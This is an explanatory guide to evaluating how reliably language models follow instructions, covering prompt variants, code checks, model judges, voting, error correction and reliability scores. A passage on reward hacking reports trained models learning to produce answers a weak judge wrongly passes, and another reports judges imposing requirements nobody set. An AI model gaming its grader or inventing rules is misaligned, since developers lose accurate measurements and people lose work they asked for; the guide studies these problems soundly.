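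A tester also needs repeated samples to find unstable behavior, because they show whether a prompt that failed once fails again. They don't produce more failures for the same total number of responses. If every prompt has a 5% failure rate, sampling 1,000 prompts once reveals about 50 failures, each on a different prompt. Sampling 100 prompts ten times also reveals about 50 failures, but on about 40 prompts.

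A small pilot can help divide the budget between repeated runs and new problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends running each problem two or three times, estimating how much of the variation comes from repetition, and using the rest of the budget on new problems if further repeats would add little. That advice is for averages on coding tasks with nearly deterministic settings. It is unclear whether it holds at the higher temperatures typical of repeated sampling.

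The tester can also run some tasks more often than others. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares a method for doing this with uniform random sampling on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. With 1,100 responses per model configuration, the method gave narrower confidence intervals on average for 15 of the 16 configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. The method is also designed to estimate an average precisely, so it would not necessarily find more unstable items.

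*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, to examine what happens when a tester runs out of prompts. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance, so the best plan used new questions first. Once all 200 available questions were in use, a plan that only added questions could not improve, but asking each question in different wordings reduced the error further.

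### Repeating a prompt and varying it

Different wordings are also useful because ten samples of the email prompt show only how reliably the model follows that exact prompt, not what it would do if a colleague phrased it differently or changed the limit from 60 words to 70.

In a pilot on such small changes, Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with a word-count requirement and replaced the number with every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, asking in turn for "at least", "at most" and "around" that many words. This gave 10,944 prompts. Qwen3-8B's results changed sharply between neighboring numbers, and "around" was the hardest requirement. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, even though any response that meets the first limit also meets the second. The larger Qwen3-32B was also unstable.

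They then built IFEval++, which has 541 test cases of ten related prompts each. Every case contains one original IFEval prompt and nine variants, three of each kind:

- Rephrasing keeps the task and the constraints but changes the wording.
- Distractor addition adds a compatible instruction, such as separating paragraphs with a blank line, which the scoring ignores.
- Reconfiguration changes a constraint, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". If the constraint has no adjustable value, as with JSON format, it changes the task instead.

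A language model wrote the variants. Another model, which had the scoring code in its prompt, rejected any that seemed contradictory or impossible to score. In a test with 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, this check caught 2,997.

The metric, reliable@k, is 1 for a case if the model passes all k related prompts and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over cases, which is ordinary accuracy when k = 1. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding and one response per prompt, so changes in the result come almost entirely from the prompt, not from chance.

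They tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. GPT-5 was the most reliable, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on reliable@10, a relative drop of 18.3%. The largest relative drop was 61.8%, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B. Accuracy did not fully predict reliability. Among the open models, Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th on the original prompts but seventh on reliable@10.

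Part of the drop is inevitable, since passing all ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time, it would have passed all ten in 66% of cases. Its actual score was higher, which suggests its failures are concentrated in certain cases, unless the variants were easier than the originals.

GPT-5 was most reliable when prompts were rephrased. It passed the original and all three rephrased prompts in 90.4% of cases, compared with 88.7% for reconfigured prompts and 86.5% for those with distractors. Most of the other models also did better with rephrasing than with the other two changes. This makes sense because rephrasing keeps the requested response the same, whereas the other two changes alter it slightly.

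Dong and colleagues also sampled each original prompt ten times at temperature 1 for four models and calculated pass^10, which here means the share of prompts on which all ten samples passed. The table compares the two kinds of reliability.

| Model | Accuracy, one response (%) | pass^10, same prompt ten times (%) | reliable@10, ten related prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
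| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

For all four models, varying the prompt caused more failures than repeating it. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score fell by 6.5 percentage points when it had to pass the same prompt ten times, and by 21.1 when it had to pass ten related prompts. A tester who only repeated the original prompts would overestimate how reliably this model follows instructions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the two tests use different temperatures and some of the variants are harder. Newer models may also do better.

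The type of constraint matters when choosing which prompts to vary. Across six models, prompts that required a title averaged 99.1% accuracy and 96.0% on reliable@10. Prompts that required all capital letters averaged 79.7% and 38.7%, and those that required JSON averaged 92.5% and 56.8%. Models also differed widely on word counts. GPT-5 scored 96.0% on accuracy and 88.0% on reliable@10, while Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% and 40.0%. A tester with a limited budget might therefore vary the email's 60-word limit before its order number.

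If a variant changes a constraint, the checklist has to change too. When a variant allows 70 words, item 1 has to test for 70, and the variant needs its own mark table because the columns no longer mean the same thing. Ten variants of the email prompt also don't count as ten unrelated prompts when the tester calculates the error of an average, because a model that struggles with one will probably struggle with the others.

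At temperatures above zero, the tester should also sample several responses to each variant of a prompt. Suppose a model passes two variants equally often, 80% of the time. With one response to each, the results will differ 32% of the time by chance, and the tester may wrongly attribute the difference to the wording.

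## Marking each response against each item

Scoring ten responses to the email prompt against a six-item checklist takes 60 marks. A program can fill in 30 of them by checking the word limit, the order number and the exclamation marks. A judge fills in the other 30, for the apology, the cause of the delay and the closing question. A mistake by either will appear in the mark table as a success or failure of the model under test.

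### Code checks

A code check replaces the checklist question with a rule that a program can apply. For item 1, the program might remove the subject line, split the rest of the email at every space and count the pieces. It always gives the same email the same mark, but its rule may not quite match the requirement. "Sorry – your order is late" has five words, but the program counts six pieces because the dash has a space on either side, so an email of exactly 60 words with one such dash would fail. A check for item 2 can wrongly pass an email with the order number "482135", because a search for "48213" also finds those digits there.

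These errors are systematic, so a model that uses many dashes would seem to break the word limit more often than a model that writes equally long emails without them. The tester can catch most of these errors by first trying the program on a few handmade emails, such as one with 60 words, one with 61, one with a dash and one with a longer order number.

Finding the text that a rule applies to can be harder than checking the rule. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for ten titles of at most eight words each. A program can easily count the words, but it first has to find the titles, which the response may number, put in bold or surround with commentary. One solution is to have a model copy out the titles and a program count the words in each. The tester should still compare some of the copies with the original responses, because the program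 can't count the words in a title that the model left out.

### What to give the judge

The judge needs the response, the item and any rule for doubtful cases, such as one saying that "problems at the warehouse" is too vague to count as a cause. It usually gets the original prompt as well. It should not see the other responses, because it might compare them with each other instead of checking each one against the item.

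A sample answer can also mislead the judge. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of online medical consultations, had a judge mark models' replies to patients without showing it the real physician's reply, so that it would not penalise a model for answering in a different style. If the tester showed the judge a sample email, it might likewise fail a good apology for using different words.

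Even the original prompt can distract a judge. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges on research reports and on records of coding agents at work. One item required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. The judge DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English reply because the user had written in English, so it applied a general rule of politeness instead of the item. Telling the judge to mark only what the item requires may help.

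If an item applies only under a condition, the judge also needs a third answer. Furuhashi and colleagues let their judges answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", and the "n/a" answers would give the tester the blank cells needed for the earlier refund example.

The tester can also ask the judge to support each mark with a short explanation, as both of Peng and colleagues' judge prompts do. Their prompt for research reports asks for the mark before the explanation, while their prompt for coding records asks for the explanation first. Explaining first is safer, because an explanation written after the mark cannot change it. The order matters less for judges that reason at length before they answer, as nearly all of those in the study did.

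A quotation is better evidence than an explanation, because a program can check that the quoted words appear in the email. For item 4, the judge would have to quote the sentence that names the warehouse closure before answering "yes". For an item that forbids something, it would have to quote the offending words before answering "no". A genuine quotation can still be irrelevant, but the tester can quickly see that.

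### How accurate judges are

IF-RewardBench is the closest published test of this step, because its data are essentially a collection of mark tables. Wen and colleagues took instructions from 14 existing benchmarks and from real use, and added some that a model had made more complex. For each instruction, a single model wrote eight responses. They counted one response as clearly better than another if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more, and dropped any response that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than another. The final benchmark has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 responses from 16 models.

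Every response has a reference mark for each constraint. Where a source benchmark came with a program for checking its constraints, Wen and colleagues used that program. Otherwise, two people from a group of 22 marked each response independently, and an inspector reviewed all their disagreements and about a third of the other cases. The two people initially agreed on 92% of marks, with a kappa of 0.67. Other people later rechecked the marks. A separate group then marked the responses to provide a human baseline for the judges.

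The judges had to mark all of a response's constraints in one call. Their results include two F1 scores. F1 on violated constraints is the harmonic mean of the share of violations that the judge caught and the share of its "no" marks that were right. F1 on met constraints is the same calculation for "yes" marks. The ranking score measures how closely the order of the responses by number of "yes" marks matches the reference order, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

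| Judge | F1, met constraints | F1, violated constraints | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |

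High scores in the first column are easy to get because the responses met 74.6% of the constraints. A judge that always answered "yes" would score about 0.85 there and zero in the second column. Qwen-3-32B scores barely higher than that on met constraints. The second column matters more to a tester looking for failures, and even Gemini-3-Pro scores well below people there.

The F1 scores also give a rough estimate of how many violations a judge misses. If F1 had been calculated over all the marks pooled together, the scores would imply that Gemini-3-Pro accepts about 95% of met constraints and about 40% of violated ones, and that people accept about 95% and 32%. Wen and colleagues instead calculated F1 for each instruction and averaged the results, so the true rates may differ somewhat. But the estimate suggests that the judge's main fault is accepting violated constraints.

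To detect intermittent failures, a judge must distinguish between samples from the same model, and the ranking score measures whether it can. Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.609, so it often can't identify which of two samples followed the instructions better, even when their reference marks clearly differ.

### Which constraints and responses are hardest to judge

Judges did best on constraints about numbers and format, which have fairly explicit standards. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on constraints about style and situation, such as whether a reply suits a nurse talking to a frightened child. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no mark may not work for these constraints. For the email, the tester should therefore trust a judge's mark on a "warm tone" item much less than its mark on the cause of the delay.

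Judges also had more trouble when a prompt combined its constraints in chains, where one step follows another, or in selections, where a condition decides what the response should do. They got worse as the number of constraints grew and when conversations reached four or more turns.

Responses from stronger models were harder to rank. Wen and colleagues think this is because these responses are better and differ less. That seems plausible, since a strong model is more likely to write 63 words than 200 when the limit is 60, or to apologise a second time indirectly. The judge may therefore be least reliable on the models testers most want to test. However, the result does not show how many more violations the judge misses, since any ranking is harder when the responses are nearly equal.

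About a fifth of the benchmark's instructions with a system prompt came from a source in which the system prompt and the user often contradict each other. When judges compared two whole responses to these instructions without a checklist, they tended to prefer responses that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt, although the system prompt has priority. Most judges did worse than guessing on this group, and GLM-4.6 scored −0.568. A tester should therefore settle any conflict between instructions while writing the checklist rather than leave it to the judge.

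### Newer judges and cleaner items

The best judges in *IF-RewardBench* date from late 2025. Peng and colleagues tested newer ones, including closed models accessed in April and May 2026. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each with one output, one item and a human mark. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and 843 concern coding records averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups marked every case separately, agreed on 90.4% and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

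The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met items that the judge passes and the share of violated items that it fails. A judge that passes every item gets 50%. Peng and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy for each category of item and then averaged the scores across categories.

| Judge | Research reports (%) | Coding records (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of the two groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 |
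| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |

On this test, the best judge for each kind of output is about as accurate as the people were. Newer models probably explain part of the improvement, but the items were also easier to mark. Peng and colleagues removed items that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information, and they gave the judge one item at a time. People also did better here than on IF-RewardBench, where the rough estimates correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 77% for Gemini-3-Pro and 81% for people, both far below the best scores on this test. These results are encouraging for anyone who has split and tightened their checklist items, but the same judges may not do as well on a careless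 list.

Another 2026 benchmark, *RubricEval* by Pan and colleagues, tests judges on individual instruction-following items. It is closer to the email task because it uses short chat responses, but Peng and colleagues point out that it has few human annotations.

### One item per call, or the whole list

Marking the three judged items on ten emails takes 30 calls with a separate call for each item, or ten with one call per email. Wen and colleagues chose the second method for their judges, citing earlier work that found it cheaper and better for reasoning models.

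Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on a fifth of their benchmark, using six judges. For research reports, putting two to four items in a call changed the score by between −6.5 and +2.3 percentage points, with no consistent trend. For coding records, every judge did worse with four or five items in a call, often by more than ten points, and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five. Peng and colleagues attribute these losses to having to search one long record for evidence on several different questions.

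The coding figures are rough because only 145 of the 843 coding items were violated. A fifth of the benchmark would contain about 29 violations, so changing a few marks could move the score by several points. Still, losses of 20 or 30 points for several judges are unlikely to be noise.

An email is much shorter than either kind of output, so marking all its items in one call may do little harm. One item per call is still safer, because a judge that has just marked one item "no" might be more likely to mark the next "no" too, making it look as if the model breaks the two instructions together. Marking an email also takes little compute, even with separate calls. For a large test, the tester could mark a few dozen emails both ways and switch to one call per email if the marks agree.

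### Strict and lenient wording

The instructions can also make the judge more or less demanding. Peng and colleagues compared their standard prompt with a strict version, which accepts only explicit and complete fulfilment, and a flexible version, which accepts equivalent wording. Their standard prompt for research reports already tells the judge to look beyond keywords, so the flexible version mostly emphasizes that instruction.

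Neither the strict nor the flexible prompt was better for every judge. On coding records, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The flexible prompt lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 8.1. On research reports, scores changed by at most four points. A strict prompt probably helps a judge that accepts too much and harms one that is already strict. The tester therefore needs to know which way a judge errs before choosing the wording, and a prompt that improved one judge may not suit its replacement.

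How strictly the judge marks should also depend on the item. "The order number is 48213" leaves no room for interpretation, but item 4 should accept "we had to close our warehouse". A good rule for doubtful cases will probably help the judge more than a general instruction to be strict, because it specifies what counts as meeting that item.

### Majority votes

A judge may give the same email different marks on different calls, because its answers are also sampled. The tester can ask it several times and take the majority mark. These votes all concern one email, so the tester can't use them to predict what the model would write next time.

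If each call has probability r of giving the right mark, independently of the others, the majority of k votes (k being odd) is right with probability

Σ C(k, j) r^j (1 − r)^(k − j), summed over every j greater than k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of k. If r is 0.8, three votes raise the accuracy to about 90% and five to 94%. If r is 0.3, three votes lower it to 22% and five to 16%. Voting helps on items the judge usually gets right and makes matters worse on those it usually gets wrong.

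Both effects appear in tests. In IF-RewardBench, GLM-4.6's ranking score rose from 0.422 to 0.460 with three votes and 0.484 with five, then stopped improving. Qwen-3-32B's score rose only from 0.285 to 0.298. Wen and colleagues found that letting the judge reason before answering mattered more than voting. Without reasoning, GLM-4.6's score fell to 0.284.

In Peng and colleagues' test, most judges' gains also came within three to five votes. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 4.3 points on coding records with five votes. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but was 3.6 points worse with nine than with one. At least five of its nine marks were right on 80.2% of coding items. On the other 19.8%, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, five votes were right 4.4% of the time, and nine votes were, by definition, never right.

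A second judge from another developer may correct errors that repeated votes cannot. Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored similarly but made quite different mistakes. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. One vote from each of three such judges should therefore correct more errors than three votes from one judge, although Peng and colleagues did not test this.

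### Whether a checklist makes a judge more accurate

Repeated votes can also show where the judge needs a checklist. Furuhashi and colleagues had a judge evaluate each case ten times without a checklist and supplied one only when the verdicts were inconsistent. They tested this with all 48 combinations of six checklist-generation methods and eight judges, and compared the results with human evaluations.

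When the judge chose the better of two responses, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations, which the researchers take as evidence that it can help. When the judge rated one response from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference in any combination. Six of the eight judges did worst at choosing between responses when they had no checklist. Similarly, the judges that Wen and colleagues tested both ways ranked responses better with a checklist than by direct comparison. GLM-4.6, for instance, scored 0.422 with a checklist and 0.270 without.

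Furuhashi and colleagues used GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters as judges, so a checklist might help newer models either less or more. They also tested only whether a checklist brings an overall verdict closer to a human one, whereas a tester needs the separate marks in any case. Their method is still useful for deciding where to focus effort. The tester can collect two or three votes on every mark and send only the disputed marks to a person or a stronger judge, though this will miss marks where a judge's votes are unanimous but wrong.

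### Errors that judges make repeatedly

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when a judge passes a response it should fail. The researchers trained models on medical and science questions, rewarding them according to a judge's marks on a list of criteria. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same responses. The researchers counted an error whenever the training judge newly passed a criterion that all three rejected. They collected 53,447 of these errors, had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each in a sentence, and grouped the descriptions. The examples below are invented.

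| Error | Share of errors | What the item requires | What the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of a compound item is missing | 32.9% | An apology and the cause of the delay | An apology alone |
| The response has too few of something | 3.1% | Three delivery options | Two delivery options |
| The judge infers a claim that is not there | 17.9% | The closure as the cause of the delay | "Our warehouse reopens on Monday" |
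| A reason or qualification is missing | 16.6% | A refusal of a refund, with the reason | The refusal alone |
| The judge accepts a related idea | 8.3% | An apology | "Thank you for your patience" |
| The judge checks only the general topic | 21.1% | The closure as the cause of the delay | "We have had a busy week at the warehouse" |

The first two rows together make up 36% of the errors. This is another reason to split compound items, since a judge cannot overlook half of an item that has only one part. In the next two rows, which together make up another 35%, the judge treats something implied or missing as if the response had stated it. Requiring the judge to quote the response should help with these errors, because there would be no such statement to quote.

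The weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. This suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of mistake less often. It is not certain, because the reference marks came from three models that may miss the same errors, and these models agreed with human graders only about as well as human graders agreed with each other. The method also looks only for false passes, so it cannot show how often a judge is too strict.

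A tester should avoid using a judge that also supplied the rewards when the model was trained, since it may pass the same failures that its rewards encouraged. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards for training on medical questions, the share of newly passed criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The trained model was increasingly producing responses that GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted.

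Other judges fail responses they should pass. Peng and colleagues found that judges sometimes add their own requirements. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed a research report that described a filter for copied code, because the report did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding records, often treating optional steps as compulsory, but lenient with research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning.

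In MedRealMM, model judges were stricter than physicians. Zhou and colleagues had three model judges and a panel of physicians mark the same Claude Opus 4.7 replies to 200 consultations, using 1,797 criteria. The score adds weights for good features and subtracts them for harmful ones. The average score out of 100 was 59.5 from the physicians' marks, compared with 52.7 from Kimi-K2.5's, 52.0 from Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's and 49.3 from GPT-5's. Most of the difference came from criteria for good features, which the physicians more often marked as met.

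It is hard to say whether the judges or the physicians were right. A physician may recognise that a reply covers a point in other words, or may generously credit it with a point it never mentions. All three judges agreed more closely with each other than with the physicians, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that their marks are correct. The studies also measured different things, since Mahmoud and colleagues counted only false passes. Together, they give a tester no reason to assume that an unfamiliar judge will be too lenient or too strict.

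### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

If the tester knows how often the judge errs in each direction, simple algebra can correct an item's pass rate. Let p be the true pass rate, a the share of compliant responses that the judge passes, and b the share of violations that it passes. The observed pass rate q is then

q = ap + b(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

As an invented example, suppose a judge passes 97% of emails that name the warehouse closure and 40% of those that do not, and that it passes 90% of a model's emails on this item. The true pass rate is (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.97 − 0.40), or 87.7%. Out of 1,000 emails, about 877 name the closure, and the judge passes 851 of them. It also passes 49 of the 123 that do not. Of the 100 emails it fails, about 26 are compliant. The measured pass rate is therefore only 2.3 percentage points too high, but about a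 quarter of the failures that the tester goes on to study are the judge's errors.

The size of the error depends on how often the model really meets the requirement. The table uses the same invented judge.

| True pass rate | Observed pass rate | Share of "no" marks that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 100% |
| 90% | 91.3% | 31% |
| 50% | 68.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 45.7% | 0.6% |
| 0% | 40% | 0% |

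The bottom row would most mislead someone looking for patterns. The model never names the closure, but the judge passes four emails in ten, so a consistent failure looks intermittent. A developer might conclude that the model can follow the instruction and only needs a few more attempts. The top row shows a milder version of the problem, in which a model that always complies seems to fail occasionally.

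Drawing more samples does not help. In the bottom row, ten samples might give an observed pass rate of 30% or 50% by chance, and 10,000 samples would give almost exactly 40%. The extra samples bring the estimate closer to q, which is the wrong number, and the tester could take the narrower margin of error as evidence that the failure really is intermittent.

The correction also magnifies chance variation, because it divides by a − b. Here that is 0.57, so the standard error becomes about 1.75 times as large. With 100 samples and an observed rate of 90%, it grows from 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points. With few samples, the formula can give an impossible answer. If all ten emails pass, it estimates the true rate at 105%, which the tester should read as 100%. If a and b are nearly equal, the judge's marks hardly depend on the emails, so no formula can recover the true rate from them.

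To estimate a and b, a person has to mark some of the same emails without seeing the judge's marks. A random sample of 100 emails would contain only about 12 violations in this example, so the estimate of b would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The corrected pass rate would be 90% if b were 26%, and 84% if b were 54%. The tester can get more violations by deliberately writing faulty emails, but these violations may be easier to spot than the model's own.

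For a single test, it is often easier to check all the judge's "no" marks and a random selection of its "yes" marks. In the example, the person would find that about 94.5% of the emails marked "yes" and 26.3% of those marked "no" are compliant. The true pass rate is 0.90 × 0.945 + 0.10 × 0.263, which again gives 87.7%. Checking every "no" mark also removes the false failures from the table before anyone tries to explain them. These percentages apply only to this set of emails because they change with the model's pass rate.

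Published error rates may not be comparable with b, which is a share of violations. Mahmoud and colleagues report that GPT-5 wrongly passed 4.4% of medical criteria, measured against the majority of their three stronger models. This is a share of all marks. If violations made up 11% of the marks, the judge would have missed 40% of the violations.

A single value of b can also hide large differences between items. A judge that misses 40% of violations overall might miss them at random, so every constraint that the model always breaks would show a pass rate near 40%. Or it might miss every violation on some items and none on others, so some constraints that the model always breaks would appear to be always met. GPT-OSS-120B's repeated errors on the same coding items suggest that real judges do some of each. The tester should therefore estimate a and b separately for each important item, because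 an average over the items about apologies and closing questions could be badly wrong for the item about the cause of the delay.

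## Turning the marks into scores

Suppose a tester has sampled ten emails from one model and marked each against the six checklist items. The results below are invented, and every mark is correct.

| Sample | At most 60 words? | Order number? | Exactly one apology? | Cause? | No exclamation marks? | Closing question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
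| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 9 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Item pass rate | 70% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The item pass rates in the last row show what the model gets wrong, which here is mainly the word limit. The share of marks passed pools all the columns, and 54 of the 60 marks are "yes", or 90%. The full-pass rate, the share of samples that meet every item, is only 40%. If a shop sent these emails unchecked, six out of ten would break one of its instructions, which the 90% doesn't reveal.

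The item pass rates don't determine the full-pass rate, which could be anywhere from 40% to 70% here. It is 40% because no email fails two items. If the emails with the wrong cause or the extra apology had also been among the three long ones, seven emails would have passed every item.

The share of marks passed also depends on how many easy items the checklist contains. If the prompt had 14 more requirements that the model always met, such as writing in English, 194 of 200 marks would be "yes" and the average would rise to 97%. The full-pass rate would stay at 40%. However, under the full-pass rate, a 61-word email fails just as gibberish does. The full-pass rate is also more sensitive to judge error, because one false "no" fails a perfect email. If a judge independently passed 97% of compliant emails on each of the three judged items, only 91% of perfect emails would count as full passes.

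### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two other scores cover several emails sampled from the same prompt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is a full pass. It suits a shop that generates three drafts and has an employee pick a correct one. A high pass@3 is of little use without someone or something to recognise the correct draft. Pass^k is the probability that all k samples are full passes, which is what matters if the shop sends all three drafts unchecked.

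To estimate these scores from the table, imagine picking three of the ten emails at random. There are 120 possible groups of three. In 20 of them all three emails fail, so the other 100 contain at least one full pass, and pass@3 is 100/120, or 83%. In only four groups are all three emails full passes, so pass^3 is 4/120, or 3.3%. In general, with n samples and c full passes,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

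pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b things out of a, and is zero if b is larger than a.

A tester might instead cube the full-pass rate, which gives a plug-in estimate of 0.4³, or 6.4%, for pass^3. This is higher than the earlier 3.3% because it allows the same email to be picked more than once. Of the 1,000 ordered ways to pick three emails with repeats allowed, 64 contain only full passes. But 40 of those 64 repeat an email, and a repeated email is not new evidence that the model can succeed again. Without repeats, 24 of the 720 ordered picks contain only full passes, which is 3.3%.

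If the model's true full-pass rate were exactly 40%, the true pass^3 would be 6.4%, which is what the plug-in estimate gives when four of ten samples are full passes. But the tester doesn't know the true rate, and ten samples from such a model will often contain three or five full passes instead. Cubing raises the estimate more after a lucky result than it lowers it after an unlucky one. Over many tests of ten samples each, the plug-in estimate would therefore average 9.3%, while the formula above would average 6.4%. Milletarì and Kundu call the formula unbiased for this reason.

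The estimate of pass^k is unbiased but imprecise. One more full pass in the table would raise the estimate of pass^3 from 3.3% to 8.3%, and one fewer would lower it to 0.8%. With a full-pass rate of 40%, Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points, far larger than the estimate. The estimate is also zero whenever there are fewer than k full passes. The table's pass^5 is therefore zero, although a model that succeeds four times in ten could occasionally succeed five times in a row.

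With several prompts, the tester should calculate pass^k for each prompt and then average the results. Calculating pass^k from the average pass rate gives a different answer. Suppose one model passes 60% of the time on each of two prompts, while another passes every time on the first prompt and 20% of the time on the second. Both average 60%, but pass^3 averages 22% for the first model and 50% for the second.

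### How average success and reliability can rank models differently

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found differences of this kind between real models. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, tests agents on business workflows, not on compliance with a checklist. An agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and looks up and changes records, for example to process a refund or update an insurance claim. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the right state. In 30 of the 507 tasks, the agent's final message must also meet one or more requirements.

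Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times. The table shows the seven with the highest average success.

| Model | Average success (%) | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 241 | 401 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 128 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 82 | 440 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2 | 102 | 449 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 231 | 360 |
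| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 68 | 476 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 38 | 453 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth by average success but second by the number of tasks it solved in all 20 attempts, with 231. Kimi K3's average is less than one percentage point lower, but it solved only 68 tasks every time. It solved more tasks at least once than any other model, including 116 more than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra failed every attempt on 147 tasks, so its result never varied on 378 tasks, compared with only 99 for Kimi K3. Retrying would therefore rarely help GPT-6 Astra but would often help Kimi K3, if something could detect that the first attempt had failed.

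The counts are safer to compare than the paper's pass^20 figures. Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one gives zero for every task with fewer than 20 successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. But under the plug-in estimate, a task with 19 successes contributes 0.95^20, or 36%, even though the agent failed it once. This raises GPT-5.4's score from 25.2%, its share of tasks solved every time, to 30.6%. Claude Opus 5's published score of 47.53% exactly equals its share of tasks solved every time, so Li and colleagues may not have calculated every figure the same way. GPT-6 Astra is second on either measure.

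The simulated user's replies were also sampled, so an agent could face different wording on each attempt, and Li and colleagues counted technical errors as failures. Some of the variation between attempts therefore came from sources other than the models being tested. The ranking may be quite different for constraints such as word limits. The results are still good evidence that reporting only average success can hide a large difference in reliability.

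### The expected worst response

An all-or-nothing score doesn't show how bad the failures are. For that, a tester can use worst-at-k, the expected lowest score among k samples. In the email table, four samples score 1 and the other six score 5/6. The lowest of three scores is 1 only if all three are full passes, which has a probability of 1/30, and otherwise it is 5/6. Worst-at-3 is therefore

(1/30) × 1 + (29/30) × (5/6) = 0.839

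If the scores vary more, the tester sorts them from lowest to highest as s_1, s_2, …, s_n and calculates

worst-at-k = Σ s_i C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed over i from 1 to n

Here C(n − i, k − 1) counts the groups of k in which s_i is the lowest score. If a response can only score 0 or 1, worst-at-k is the same as pass^k.

The two measures can disagree about which model is better. Suppose a second model writes nine perfect emails and one that fails all six items.

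| Score | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of marks passed | 90% | 90% |
| Full-pass rate | 40% | 90% |
| pass@3 | 83% | 100% |
| pass^3 | 3.3% | 70% |
| worst-at-3 | 0.839 | 0.700 |

The second model follows all the instructions far more often, but its one failure is much worse. A shop that mainly wants correct emails should choose the second model, but one that worries about sending a customer nonsense, and can accept emails that run a little long, might choose the first.

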